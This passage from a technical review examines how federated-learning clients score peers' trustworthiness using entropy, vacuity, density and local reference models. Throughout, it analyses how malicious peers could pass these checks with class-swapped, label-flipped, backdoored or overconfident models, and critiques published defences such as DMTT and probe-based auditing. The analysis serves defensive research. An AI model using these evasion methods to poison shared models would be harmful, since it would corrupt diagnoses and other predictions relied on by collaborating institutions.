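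Suppose peer A is right on 85% of the city hospital's scans and assigns 85% probability to its answer each time. Peer B is right on 75% and, before any scaling, assigns 75%. The last column of the table gives each peer's trust score under Shi and colleagues' formula for a client without labels:

| Peer | Logits multiplied by | Accuracy | Confidence | Entropy | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
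| A | 1 | 85% | 85.0% | 0.423 | 0.39 |
| B | 1 | 75% | 75.0% | 0.562 | 0.19 |
| B | 2 | 75% | 90.0% | 0.325 | 0.53 |
| B | 3 | 75% | 96.4% | 0.154 | 0.78 |

The score ranks the two peers correctly when both are calibrated. Once B doubles its logits, it ranks above A even though it has not improved. In UM-pFSSL, the client keeps the prediction with the lowest entropy, so B would then also provide the pseudo-label for any scan that both peers had to label.

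An honest peer can become overconfident without deliberately scaling up its logits. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the usual training loss by making its logits larger. A client that trains for many passes over a few hundred examples can easily reach this point, while one with a large, varied dataset still makes training errors, which limit its confidence. Selecting for low entropy may therefore favour the clients that have overfitted most.

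Vacuity isn't on a common scale either. In an evidential model like Murmura's, adding 2 to every logit multiplies all the evidence by 7.4 and again leaves the order of the classes unchanged. With six classes and 4 units of evidence, all for one class, the vacuity falls from 0.60 to 0.17.

Averaging over many scans doesn't solve this problem, because the error is the same on every scan. Temperature scaling doesn't reliably solve it either, because a model calibrated on a peer's own data may still be overconfident on the client's data.

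### Which scans the client has

The average entropy on a client's unlabelled data is also only an estimate of the average over its future cases. Sampling noise is the easier part of the problem because it shrinks with more data. If a peer's entropy varies from scan to scan with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of its average is 0.02 over 100 scans and 0.002 over 10,000. A Murmura client uses up to 100 validation examples, which is enough to separate very different peers but not very similar ones.

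Skew is harder to deal with. Suppose 90% of the city hospital's stored, unlabelled scans come from routine check-ups, but half of its future cases will be emergencies. Peer A averages an entropy of 0.10 on routine scans and 0.50 on emergency scans, while peer B averages 0.20 on both. On the stored scans, A averages 0.14 and looks better than B. On the future mix, A would average 0.30 and B would be the better choice. Using another 90,000 stored scans would make the hospital more certain of the wrong ranking, because they would have the same skew.

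Averages also hide errors on rare cases. If 1% of patients have a certain disease, a peer trained without any examples of it can classify every scan as healthy with 99.9% confidence. It scores well on both average entropy (0.008) and accuracy (99%), but misses every patient with the disease. A peer that has learned to recognise the disease will probably be less confident on some borderline scans and get a worse entropy score.

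### Estimating accuracy without labels

A client can make better use of confidence scores if it doesn't treat them as probabilities of being correct. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative, average thresholded confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The method uses labelled data from the model's original distribution to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of unlabelled examples above the same threshold.

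An honest peer could choose the threshold on its held-out data and send it along with its model. For example, a peer with 90% accuracy would choose 0.82 if 90% of its held-out scans had a confidence above that. If only 70% of the city hospital's scans exceed 0.82, the hospital estimates that the model will be 70% accurate on them. With two classes, multiplying the logits by a constant above 1 raises the threshold too and leaves the estimate unchanged, so peer B's inflated confidence would not raise its estimated accuracy.

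Garg and colleagues reported estimates of model accuracy that were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, across several image datasets and kinds of shift. This suggests that a model's confidence is often informative about its accuracy on new data. They also proved that, in general, identifying a model's accuracy without labels is as hard as identifying the best possible predictor, so every such method depends on assumptions about how the data have changed.

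The two hospitals with different limits show why. The neighbour's model has perfect accuracy at home, and its confidence on the city hospital's scans looks the same as at home, so the method would estimate 100% accuracy when the true accuracy is 88%. No other method could do better without labels, because the same scans and model are compatible with 100% accuracy if the hospitals share a rule and 88% if they don't. Any single estimate must be at least 6 percentage points off in one of these cases.

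Measurements of federated models don't yet show how large the problem is between real institutions. Kumar and colleagues come close with a study of six medical imaging datasets, which used conformal prediction instead of measuring calibration error. This method gives a set of possible diagnoses for each image, and uses labelled calibration examples to make the set large enough to contain the true diagnosis with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds only if the calibration examples and the new image are exchangeable, which roughly means that they could have come in any order from the same source.

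When the target was 80%, a threshold based on all clients' pooled calibration data gave sets that contained the true diagnosis for 76% to 81% of images, depending on the dataset. When the target was 90%, the range was 89% to 94%. These errors are modest on average, but an individual client can still do much worse than the rest.

TrustFed finds the clients whose calibration images are most similar to the new image in the model's internal features and uses the largest of their thresholds. This raised coverage to between 80% and 88% for the 80% target. The sets were also larger for all six datasets at that target, although Kumar and colleagues write that the improvement didn't require larger sets. For skin lesions, the average set grew from 1.37 diagnoses to 2.33. TrustFed also relies on similar images having similarly reliable labels. If the nearest client followed a different diagnostic rule,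 its threshold would guarantee coverage of its own diagnoses, not the hospital's.

### Weighting predictions by density

Density-based methods try to measure directly how familiar an input is, instead of inferring it from confidence. *Who to Trust?* (Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to federated distillation, in which clients exchange predictions on shared public examples instead of parameters, as in Fan and colleagues' method. The paper focuses on clients that are each trained on only some of the classes. A client trained only on cats and dogs still has to make a prediction for a public picture of a ship, and averaging would give that guess the same weight as the prediction of a client trained on ships.

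Their method, uncertainty-weighted averaging (UWA), works as follows:

1. Each client trains on its private labelled data.
2. It runs its model on labelled examples that it held out from training, 20% of its private data, and fits a density model to the logits. This is a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each class the client knows. (The appendix describes fitting it to the training data instead.)
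3. The client sends the server its density model and its predictions for the public examples.
4. For each public example, the server computes how typical the client's logits are for that client, and gives typical ones more weight.
5. Every client trains on the weighted averages of the predictions, which serve as pseudo-labels.

If $\ell_i(x)$ is the logarithm of the density that client $i$'s mixture gives to its logits for example $x$, the weight is

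$$w_i(x) = \frac{e^{\tau \ell_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\tau \ell_j(x)}}.$$

UWA sets $\tau = 1$, while $\tau = 0$ would give a plain average. The smoothed version, sUWA, sets $\tau = 0.25$ to prevent one or two clients from getting almost all the weight. The weights differ from example to example, so a client can have a lot of weight on pictures of cats and almost none on pictures of ships. A single trust score for the whole model would not allow this.

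Kovalchuk and colleagues bound the expected squared distance between the combined prediction and $p^*(x)$, the prediction of the model that minimises the average loss over all clients:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_{\text{agg}}(x) - p^*(x)\rVert^2 \;\le\; B_w^2 + \sigma^2\big(\rho + (1-\rho)\chi\big), \qquad \chi = \mathbb{E}\sum_i w_i(x)^2.$$

$B_w^2$ is the squared bias, the part of the error that doesn't average out. $\sigma^2$ bounds the random part of each client's error, and $\rho$ bounds the correlation between these random errors. $\chi$ measures how concentrated the weights are. With 20 clients, it is 0.05 if all have equal weight and 0.5 if two split all the weight equally. At $\rho = 0.2$, moving from the first case to the second raises the random part of the bound from $0.24\sigma^2$ to $0.60\sigma^2$. Concentrating the weight is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared bias by more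 than this increase, which is likely when many clients are guessing and unlikely when all of them have learned the classes.

A further theorem shows that training in the last step converges to within some distance of the optimum, under assumptions about the smoothness of the loss and how well the public examples represent the clients' task. A smaller error in the combined prediction reduces that distance. The result covers one round with fixed pseudo-labels, so it doesn't guarantee that the models keep improving from round to round.

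The experiments used 20 clients and varied the number of classes that each client knew. Yahoo Answers is a collection of questions and answers in ten topics, and CIFAR-100 has photographs in 100 classes. The table shows the best test accuracy over all classes, in percent, averaged over three random seeds:

| Dataset | Classes per client | Equal weights | UWA | sUWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 10 | 21.70 | 39.51 | 38.33 |
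| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 10 | 65.33 | 68.96 | 71.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 of 10 | 75.42 | 73.16 | 74.98 |
| Yahoo Answers | 2 of 10 | 49.61 | 56.46 | 56.66 |
| Yahoo Answers | 9 of 10 | 61.92 | 61.97 | 62.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 of 100 | 52.73 | 59.82 | 60.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 of 100 | 66.79 | 64.91 | 66.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90 of 100 | 69.43 | 67.67 | 68.35 |

Density weighting helped most when clients differed most. A CIFAR-10 client that knows two of the ten classes can't exceed 20% accuracy alone. Equal weights barely improved on 20%, while UWA nearly doubled it. On CIFAR-100 with 90 classes per client, however, sUWA was 1.1 points behind plain averaging and UWA was 1.8 behind. Both gaps were several times the variation between seeds, so the claim that the methods match plain averaging when clients are similar is too generous. The bound gives a reason to expect these gaps, since equal weights minimise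 the random part of the error.

These experiments compared density weighting only with equal weighting. They support giving clients less influence on examples unfamiliar to them, but they don't show that density identifies those examples better than entropy or vacuity would.

### What density leaves unsolved

Densities aren't on a common scale either, and their bias is in the opposite direction. If a client multiplies its logits by $c$ and refits its mixture, the mixture becomes $c$ times as wide in each of its $C$ dimensions, one per class. Its log-density falls by $C \ln c$ on every example, even though the client is just as familiar with them as before. With ten classes, doubling the logits divides the client's UWA weight relative to the others by 1,024, and its sUWA weight by 5.7. With 100 classes, making the logits just 1% larger divides the UWA weight by 2.7.

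Entropy favours clients with large logits, while UWA favours clients with small ones. UWA's preference for small logits might be one reason why its weights become so concentrated and why it performs worse than plain averaging when clients are alike. Kovalchuk and colleagues suggest that overfitted clients produce unreliable density models, and both effects could occur together. They also interpret the UWA weight, with equal priors, as the probability that example $x$ belongs to client $i$. That interpretation would require every client's density to describe the same quantity, but each one describes the logits of a different network.

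An unusual input can also produce typical logits. The heart model reduces each scan to two numbers, and an adult whose heart is as wide as a sick child's gets the same logits as the child. The density is high even though the diagnosis may be wrong.

Density models don't detect label disagreement. The neighbouring hospital's density model would correctly classify the city hospital's scans as familiar, and the server would give the neighbouring hospital's predictions full weight. The bound doesn't rule this out because its target $p^*$ minimises the average loss over all clients. If the hospitals follow different labelling rules, $p^*$ is a compromise between them, and a combined prediction could match $p^*$ perfectly and still be wrong for the city hospital.

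The method also needs public examples that cover all the classes. Kovalchuk and colleagues acknowledge that these may not exist for medical or financial data. On Yahoo Answers, increasing the public set from 500 to 2,000 examples raised accuracy by about 17 points, so a small substitute set could lower accuracy considerably.

A client can compare each input's density with a threshold based on its own data, so it doesn't need to compare densities between clients. *Dirichlet-based Uncertainty Quantification for Personalized Federated Learning with Improved Posterior Networks*, by Kotelevskii, Horváth and colleagues, describes a method like this called FedPN, in which each client has a local model and a shared global one. The client uses its local model when the density of an input's internal features under its own training data is above the threshold, and the global model otherwise. It sets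 the threshold by assuming that a fixed share of its own calibration examples, typically 10%, are outliers.

FedPN extends an earlier evidential model, NatPN, which multiplies the class probabilities by a learned density to get the evidence. Kotelevskii and colleagues found that NatPN's training distorts this density. If an input is so ambiguous that the correct class gets a probability of only $1/K$, changing the density barely changes the main part of the loss, and the penalty on confident outputs then pushes the density down. A common but ambiguous kind of scan can therefore look unfamiliar, much as it can under Murmura's loss. They therefore trained the density separately, by making the observed features as probable as possible.

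They tested FedPN with 20 clients that each had two or three classes. In the table, "own classes" are those that the client trained on, and the last column shows how the local model does on them if the client never switches:

| Dataset | Unseen classes | Own classes | Own classes, local model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.2% | 84.3% | 95.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 62.2% | 87.1% | 92.2% |
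| CIFAR-10 | 28.8% | 59.1% | 75.1% |

On MNIST, clients used density to decide almost perfectly when to switch to the global model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unseen classes was only 28.8%, and switching also lowered accuracy on the classes clients knew by 16 points. Kotelevskii and colleagues suggest that either the density model failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images or the threshold was badly chosen. The global model may also have been weak, since plain federated averaging got 23.3% on the same unseen classes, and a client that correctly recognises an unfamiliar image still needs a competent model to switch to.

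## When a peer is malicious

An honest peer's uncertainty is informative to the extent that training links it to the data the peer has seen. A malicious peer can break this link because it chooses the model that the client tests. Suppose the peer knows how the client calculates trust scores and can alter its own training data, parameters or both, but has never seen the client's data. It can still search for a harmful model that scores well. Scaling up the logits is one way to raise a model's score, but some harmful models score well without it.

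### Swapped classes

Entropy is a sum with one term per class, so the order of the classes doesn't matter. Vacuity depends only on the total of the Dirichlet parameters, which doesn't depend on order either. For any reordering $\pi$ of the classes,

$$H(p_{\pi(1)},\dots,p_{\pi(C)}) = H(p_1,\dots,p_C), \qquad \frac{K}{\sum_k \alpha_{\pi(k)}} = \frac{K}{\sum_k \alpha_k}.$$

A peer that consistently swaps two classes therefore gets exactly the same score as the honest model. The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also stays the same, as long as every version of the model swaps the same two classes.

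Suppose the city hospital sorts scans into "healthy", "pneumonia" and "enlarged heart". An honest peer has an evidential model, and a malicious peer has the same model with "healthy" and "pneumonia" swapped. The table gives both models' Dirichlet parameters for three scans, in that order of classes:

| True class | Honest model | Swapped model | Entropy of either | Vacuity of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
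| Healthy | (16, 2, 2) | (2, 16, 2) | 0.639 | 0.15 |
| Pneumonia | (3, 6, 1) | (6, 3, 1) | 0.898 | 0.30 |
| Enlarged heart | (1, 1, 28) | (1, 1, 28) | 0.291 | 0.10 |

The honest model gets all three scans right, and the swapped model gets only the last one right. Without labels, the hospital would give both a trust score of 0.45 under UM-pFSSL's formula, or 0.82 if it used one minus the mean vacuity. More scans wouldn't help the hospital tell the models apart, because their uncertainties are equal on every scan.

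If labels for these scans were available, Murmura's default formula would give the honest model a score of 0.82 and the swapped one 0.54. Both would pass because the threshold always stays below 0.25. The peer described earlier, which is always wrong and fully certain, would also pass.

A peer can get this result without editing its model by swapping two labels throughout its training data. The learning problem is the same except that the two names are exchanged, so ordinary training should produce predictions as certain as before.

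Flipping labels in one direction can even raise a peer's trust score. Suppose a peer relabels all its pneumonia cases as healthy before training. An ideal model of the relabelled data would add the probability of pneumonia to the probability of healthy, so its prediction for the second scan would be (0.9, 0, 0.1) instead of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.325. Merging two classes can never raise entropy, because it only removes a distinction the model may have been unsure about. Over the three scans, the entropy-based trust score rises from 0.45 to 0.73. This peer would also have the lowest entropy on every scan, so in UM-pFSSL it would supply all three pseudo-labels in place of the honest model.

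A client that knows roughly how common each class is could notice some of these changes. If 90% of the hospital's patients are healthy, the client has reason to distrust a model that diagnoses pneumonia in 90% of them. But this check uses the predicted classes, not their uncertainty, and it fails when the swapped classes are equally common.

Other defences use labels. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a defence against label flipping, has each participating client send one accuracy figure with its update. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), several evaluators test models on a public benchmark, and each peer builds a reputation from the results over many rounds. The public benchmark replaces the private dataset that the server holds in FLTrust, but *OpenCLAW-Nexus* acknowledges that the scheme still needs an external reference benchmark.

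### Backdoors and clean data

A backdoor changes a model's answers only for inputs that contain the trigger. If a share $q$ of the client's examples contains it, the mean entropy of a backdoored model and that of its honest counterpart differ by at most

$$(1-q)\,d + q\ln C,$$

where $d$ is the average absolute difference between their entropies on clean examples. The client normally has no examples with the trigger, so $q$ is zero and only $d$ remains. Even if one of the city hospital's 10,000 scans happened to contain the trigger, it could change the mean entropy by at most 0.00007 in a two-class problem. The change would probably be downwards, since a strong backdoor makes the model certain of the target class.

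There is also good reason to expect $d$ to be small. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) defines the attacker's training objective as a sum of three terms: the usual loss on clean data, a loss that installs the backdoor, and a penalty for being detectable by the defence. An honest client minimises the same usual loss, so the attacker's model and an honest one learn much the same task on clean data. Training for clean accuracy also lowers entropy on that data, so a client that favours low-entropy peers doesn't create a conflict for the attacker.

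This argument doesn't prove that $d$ is small, because models with equal accuracy can have very different entropies. The available measurements are of accuracy. Pan and Tang trained text classifiers with plain federated averaging and raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 30%. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, rose from 39.3% to 59.4%. Accuracy on clean text fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%.

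In the corresponding experiment with images, clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 78.7% as the attack success rate rose from 23.8% to 59.9%. Backdoors can therefore lower clean accuracy, but a client that had never seen the unattacked model would have trouble recognising a 5-point drop. These figures are also for averaged models, and the paper doesn't report the entropy of the malicious peers' own models on clean data.

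### Random corruption

Unlike swapped classes and backdoors, random label corruption can raise uncertainty. If a peer flips 30% of its labels at random in a two-class problem, an ideal model predicts class probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3 for scans it would otherwise classify with near certainty, and the entropy rises from near zero to 0.611. However, a large network trained for long enough can memorise the random labels and may become confident again.

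Random changes to the parameters can move entropy in either direction. They weaken the relation between the input and the prediction, but they also change the size of the logits, and entropy responds to size whether or not the logits mean anything. Suppose a ruined two-class model outputs a random gap between its two logits, with a mean of zero. It is right half the time, however large the typical gap:

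| Standard deviation of the gap | Accuracy | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.01 |

A client that trusts low entropy would reject the model in the top row and accept the one in the bottom row. Moderate noise in a trained network may well raise entropy, because it reduces the correct class's lead, but very strong noise tends to produce very large logits and near-certain predictions.

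Monte Carlo dropout might expose some of these models. Switching off different units could change the predicted class, so the average over many passes would be more spread out than any single prediction. An evidential model that runs once lacks this safeguard. If it uses the exponential to turn logits into evidence, as Murmura does, one very large positive logit is enough to bring its vacuity close to zero.

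### DMTT: false reports and noisy models

Vaishnav and colleagues ran the most relevant test of a vacuity-based filter under attack. Their DMTT extends Murmura to clients that move around and can only reach others within range. Clients exchange models and signed reports about who is connected to whom, and a malicious client may falsify both.

DMTT detects false reports by checking them against clients' own exchanges. If client A has just exchanged messages with client B, B's report of its connections should include A. If it doesn't, A records a contradiction. A keeps running totals of evidence for and against each peer, giving older evidence less weight. It calculates a peer's topology trust from the share of evidence that supports that peer, and lowers the result when there is little evidence overall.

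A peer must pass three checks before a client averages with it:

- **Compatibility:** its Murmura score, which combines vacuity with accuracy on the client's labelled examples, is at least 60% of the score that the client's own model gets.
- **Topology trust:** its trust as a source of reports is at least 0.25.
- **Parameter norm:** the overall size of its parameters is at most five times that of the client's own.

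The client then ranks the remaining peers by a combination of compatibility, topology trust, link quality and communication overhead. It averages its model with those of at most five of them, giving its own model half the weight.

The main experiments simulated 100 clients for 50 rounds at partition α 0.5, with three random seeds. The clients moved at random in a square area, and about half of the others were in range of each client at any time. Between 10% and 80% of clients were Byzantine. These sent models corrupted with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10, and reported connections only to one another. (A smaller check ran the software as separate processes for ten clients, and its final accuracies were within 7 percentage points of the simulation.)

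DMTT's accuracy for honest clients stayed above 86.2% on UCI HAR and 82.9% on PAMAP2 at every Byzantine share, while plain averaging never exceeded 22% on UCI HAR or 9.5% on PAMAP2. Vaishnav and colleagues report that Byzantine peers received exactly zero weight in every round. The UCI HAR figures, in percent, show how this compared with training alone and with Krum:

| Byzantine share | DMTT | Training alone | Krum |
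|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 96.0 at 10%, 93.6 at 30% | 92.0 to 92.3 | 76.8 to 88.7 |
| 40% to 60% | 88.0 to 90.7 | 91.9 to 92.2 | 73.4 to 81.9 |
| 70% | 86.2 | not given | 80.5 to 94.2, by seed |
| 80% | 90.8 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

BALANCE fell to 14.7% when 60% of clients were Byzantine. UBAR tolerated a larger share of Byzantine clients but performed worse than training alone once that share passed 50%.

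Collaboration helped on UCI HAR when few clients were malicious, but DMTT did worse than training alone when 40% or more were. This contradicts the claim that DMTT did better than training alone at every share of malicious clients on both datasets. Krum also beat DMTT at 80%, although the difference was within one standard deviation. On PAMAP2, the ranges are compatible with the claim. DMTT's lowest accuracy was 82.9%, and the accuracy of clients that trained alone ranged from 82.3% to 87.3%.

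Vaishnav and colleagues attribute the low point at 70% on UCI HAR partly to the difficulty of finding clean peers among so many malicious ones. But Byzantine peers received zero weight, and if no poisoned model entered the average, poisoning can't directly explain the lost accuracy. More likely, clients averaged with honest peers whose data didn't suit them. With fewer honest peers in range, the best five would be less compatible, and they apparently still passed the compatibility check.

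#### Which check stopped the attack?

Vaishnav and colleagues never tested the method with any of the checks removed. They varied the topology-trust threshold, how quickly old evidence fades, the smoothing of link quality and the number of collaborators, and accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point. They left the compatibility and norm thresholds unchanged in this test.

The size of the noise suggests that the norm check would have been enough. The UCI HAR network has about 177,500 parameters, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 has a norm of about $10\sqrt{177{,}500} \approx 4{,}200$. With a common initialization, an untrained network of this shape has a norm of about 11. Even if training increased that norm tenfold, the poisoned models would be far over the limit.

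The false reports were also easy to detect, since each liar left the recipient out of its report. If topology trust starts with one unit of evidence for a peer and one against, two contradictions in consecutive rounds push it below 0.25. When 30% of clients were Byzantine, liars' average trust on UCI HAR had fallen to 0.012 by the last ten rounds, compared with 0.986 for honest peers.

The compatibility check may have contributed nothing. Noise this strong would produce logits of around a million in such a network. In exact arithmetic, at least one of the six logits would be positive about 98% of the time, making vacuity practically zero. In practice, the exponentials of such large numbers overflow, so the recorded values depend on how the software handles them. With Murmura's default settings, a model with zero vacuity and the accuracy of random guessing scores 0.58. A client whose own model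 has 92% accuracy and a vacuity of 0.1 scores 0.86, so its limit is 0.52 and the poisoned model passes. The paper doesn't report the uncertainty of any poisoned model, so this estimate can't be checked against its results.

Vaishnav and colleagues also did not test an attacker whose model was confidently wrong but otherwise normal. A malicious peer can swap two classes in its model without changing the norm of the parameters, and it can still report its connections truthfully. At equal vacuity, a client with 92% accuracy would reject the peer as incompatible only if the peer's accuracy were below about 15%, which is worse than guessing among six classes. A model that swaps two of six equally common activities would be about 61% accurate, so it would pass all three checks.

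The ranking offers some protection, because lower accuracy lowers a peer's rank, and five better peers could keep it from being selected. But this protection depends on the client's labels, and on UCI HAR a client held out only about 15 examples on average. The paper's cost estimate also suggests that clients scored peers on the same examples that produced the reported accuracies. If so, those accuracies may overstate DMTT's performance.

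The convergence theory doesn't close this gap. Vaishnav and colleagues bound how far training ends from a point where the average loss is flat, and imperfect screening adds an error that grows with

$$\rho = \Delta_{\mathrm{scr}}(R+\eta G) + \delta_{\max}\Theta_B.$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total weight that any honest client gives to Byzantine peers, and $\Theta_B$ is an upper bound on the norm of a Byzantine model. The other term covers errors in the weights among honest clients. It grows with the size $\Delta_{\mathrm{scr}}$ of those errors, the bound $R$ on the norm of honest models, the learning rate $\eta$ and the bound $G$ on gradients. For small learning rates, the added error is roughly proportional to $\rho^2/\eta^2$, so lowering the learning rate increases it. If $\delta_{\max}$ is zero, Byzantine peers have no influence because they get no weight, but the theory doesn't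 show that the trust score will keep $\delta_{\max}$ at zero against a different attack.

### Low entropy as a warning sign

Pan and Tang treat low entropy as a possible sign of compromise. In their active-auditing scheme, some clients audit their neighbours' models by running them on synthetic probes that belong to no class. For images, the probes are a checkerboard of extreme pixel values, random noise and a shift of whole colour channels. For text, they are random words, one word repeated and two words alternating.

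The idea is that an honest model has no reason to favour any class on such an input, so it should spread its probability widely. A backdoored model needs strong internal connections to its target class so that the trigger can override everything else, and a probe may partly activate them. For each model, the auditor calculates

$$\rho_{\mathrm{SEA}} = \max_{x}\; p_{\max}(x)\left(1-\frac{H(x)}{\ln K}\right),$$

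where $p_{\max}(x)$ is the highest class probability for probe $x$, and the maximum is over all probes and their negatives. With two classes, a model that gives (0.6, 0.4) on its most suspicious probe gets 0.02, and one that gives (0.99, 0.01) gets 0.91.

This doesn't contradict the use of low entropy as a reason for trust, because the two methods test different inputs. A good model should be certain about scans like those on which it trained and uncertain about a checkerboard:

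| Model | Entropy on the client's scans | Entropy on probes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and familiar with the scans | Low | High |
| Honest, unfamiliar with the scans and appropriately uncertain | High | High |
| Backdoored, if the audit's premise holds | Low | Low |
| Honest but overconfident | Low | Low |

A client could use both tests and prefer models that are certain on its scans but uncertain on probes. The bottom row is a problem, though, because honest networks can be very confident on images far from their training data, and a checkerboard of extreme pixels is about as far from that data as an image can be.

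Pan and Tang support their premise with a geometric argument. They argue that if a probe's internal features are random, with mean zero and identity covariance, their inner product with a class's weight vector is zero on average, so the logits should be nearly equal. But under these assumptions, the inner product's standard deviation equals the length of the weight vector, so the logits are close to equal only if the weight vectors are short. An honest model with long weight vectors could therefore be confident about noise.

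An attacker could also train its model to be uncertain about random inputs. Pan and Tang expect such a model to have unusually sharp boundaries between classes, so they also measure how much its predictions change when the auditor adds noise to its internal features. In addition, they measure activation kurtosis on 16 genuine examples, which is high when a few activations are extreme and most are ordinary. They also argue that the attacker can't prepare for private probes. However, the checkerboard and the colour shift, as the paper describes them, are fixed patterns rather than random draws, so much less of the probing is secret than the argument requires.

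#### Results and false alarms

The experiments had 20 clients, four of them auditors, and ran for 15 rounds. The text task was to classify sentences from medical abstracts into five types, and the image task was to recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign. The attackers kept the size and direction of their updates close to normal to evade defences that look for outliers. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate, in percent, when 30% of clients were malicious. In scale-free networks a few clients have many connections, while in regular networks all clients have the same number:

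| Task and network | Plain averaging | FLAME | Auditors at random | Auditors at chosen positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, scale-free | 71.1 / 59.4 | 62.1 / 12.1 | 69.1 / 28.8 | 70.7 / 9.9 |
| Text, regular | 70.3 / 75.4 | 62.3 / 7.1 | 70.1 / 26.9 | 68.8 / 19.3 |
| Images, scale-free | 78.7 / 59.9 | 73.7 / 9.9 | 84.2 / 12.7 | 85.0 / 4.1 |
| Images, regular | 79.4 / 72.6 | 72.8 / 13.7 | 85.8 / 11.1 | 85.7 / 5.0 |

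On text in regular networks, FLAME, a defence that clusters updates to find suspicious ones, stopped more attacks than auditing did, but it lowered accuracy by about 8 points compared with plain averaging. Auditing kept accuracy much higher. Choosing the auditors' positions instead of picking auditors at random lowered the attack success rate in all four settings. Pan and Tang favoured hubs and bottlenecks in scale-free networks. Regular networks have no hubs, so there they chose positions that gave as many clients as possible a neighbouring auditor. The benefit is plausible because averaging spreads a backdoor from client to client.

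Pan and Tang never tested the entropy measure alone, so how much it contributed is unknown. The weights used by clients that don't audit may also have contributed. Such a client gives 50% of the weight to its own model, 45% to neighbouring auditors and 5% to everyone else. If the auditors are honest, this limits direct influence from malicious neighbours to 5%, even if the measures are useless. The auditors would still need to protect themselves. A run with the same weights and no measures would show how much the measures add.

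The scheme also doesn't apply the low-entropy warning in the way that its explanation suggests. For each measure, the auditor finds a neighbour's distance from the median of the audited neighbours and divides it by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from that median. The neighbour's reward for the round is

$$r = e^{-(Z_{\mathrm{SEA}} + Z_{\mathrm{RS}} + Z_{\mathrm{AK}})},$$

where the three $Z$ values are these scaled distances for probe entropy, sensitivity to noise and activation kurtosis. Since distance has no sign, unusually high probe entropy lowers the reward just as unusually low entropy does. An auditor therefore looks for models that differ from the rest, and the method needs honest neighbours to be in the majority. The experiments ensured that fewer than half of any auditor's neighbours were malicious.

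By definition, at least half of the neighbours are at least the typical distance from the median, so at least one of their $Z$ values is 1 or more and their reward is at most $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. A neighbour's trust is a running average of its rewards, starting at 0.5, and the auditor excludes neighbours whose trust is 0.4 or lower. If honest neighbours' values varied independently from round to round and followed normal distributions, their average reward would be about 0.07. Applied as written, the formulas would soon exclude almost all neighbours, including honest ones.

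The high accuracies suggest either that the software behaves differently or that excluding honest neighbours did little harm in these experiments. Pan and Tang report no false-alarm rate, so the results don't show which explanation is right. They acknowledge that with extremely non-IID data, an unusual honest client becomes indistinguishable from an attacker, but they don't state how much the clients' data differed, so it is unclear how close the experiments came to that point.

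### Tests that are still missing

A short literature search found no experiment that tests an uncertainty-only filter against label flipping, backdoors or deliberately overconfident models, although one may exist. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Rangwala and colleagues included malicious clients. Qin and colleagues briefly tested an attack on clients' data, but the clients reported their own vacuity. The trust value in Chen and Zhu's TPFL measures disagreement with the group. The SureFED defence was tested against attacks, but it also compares peers with the client's own model.

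A test could keep the models, data and averaging rule fixed and change only the score, comparing entropy alone, vacuity alone, labelled accuracy and random choice. The attackers should include peers that add random noise, swap two classes, relabel one class as another, plant a backdoor or inflate their confidence. The results should include accuracy, attack success, how much weight malicious peers receive and how often the client rejects honest ones.

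Entropy and vacuity provably can't distinguish a malicious model with swapped classes from its honest counterpart. An experiment would measure how much harm the swapped model does once the client averages it in or trains on its pseudo-labels. For backdoors, the experiment would measure both this harm and how closely the malicious model's uncertainty on clean data matches an honest model's.

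## Checking peers against the client's own model or a few labels

To catch a model with swapped classes, a client needs a reference that the peer doesn't control. UWA's density weights don't provide one, since each client supplies the density model that determines its own weight. A client can check peers against a model it trained alone, its own predictions on unlabelled data, or labelled examples it kept out of training.

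### A model that no peer has touched

Heydaribeni, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SureFED*, give every client two models. The social model takes part in federated learning as usual. The local model trains only on the client's own labelled data, so a poisoned update can't reach it. (ICLR, a machine-learning conference, listed *SureFED* in 2026.)

A local model trained on few examples may be poor, so a peer that differs from it isn't necessarily bad. To allow for this, both models are Bayesian networks, which store a mean and a standard deviation for every parameter. The standard deviation is large where the training data leave the right value open. Client $i$ accepts peer $j$ if

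$$|\hat\theta_{i,k} - \bar\theta_{j,k}| \le \kappa\,\hat\sigma_{i,k} \quad \text{for every parameter } k,$$

where $\hat\theta_{i,k}$ and $\hat\sigma_{i,k}$ are the mean and standard deviation in the client's local model, $\bar\theta_{j,k}$ is the mean in the peer's social model, and $\kappa$ sets how strict the test is.

Suppose the local mean of one parameter is 0.50 and its standard deviation is 0.10. With $\kappa = 2$, the client accepts values from 0.30 to 0.70, so a peer at 0.65 passes and a peer at 0.75 fails. The result depends heavily on how certain the client is:

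| Local standard deviation | Accepted range | Peer at 0.65 | Peer at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.46 to 0.54 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.70 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 0.30 | −0.10 to 1.10 | Accepted | Accepted |

Standard deviations shrink roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so the client in the bottom row has about a ninth as much data as the one in the middle. Clients with few labels get the least protection, even though they need help most. The city hospital, with 40 labelled scans, would probably accept some peer models it should reject.

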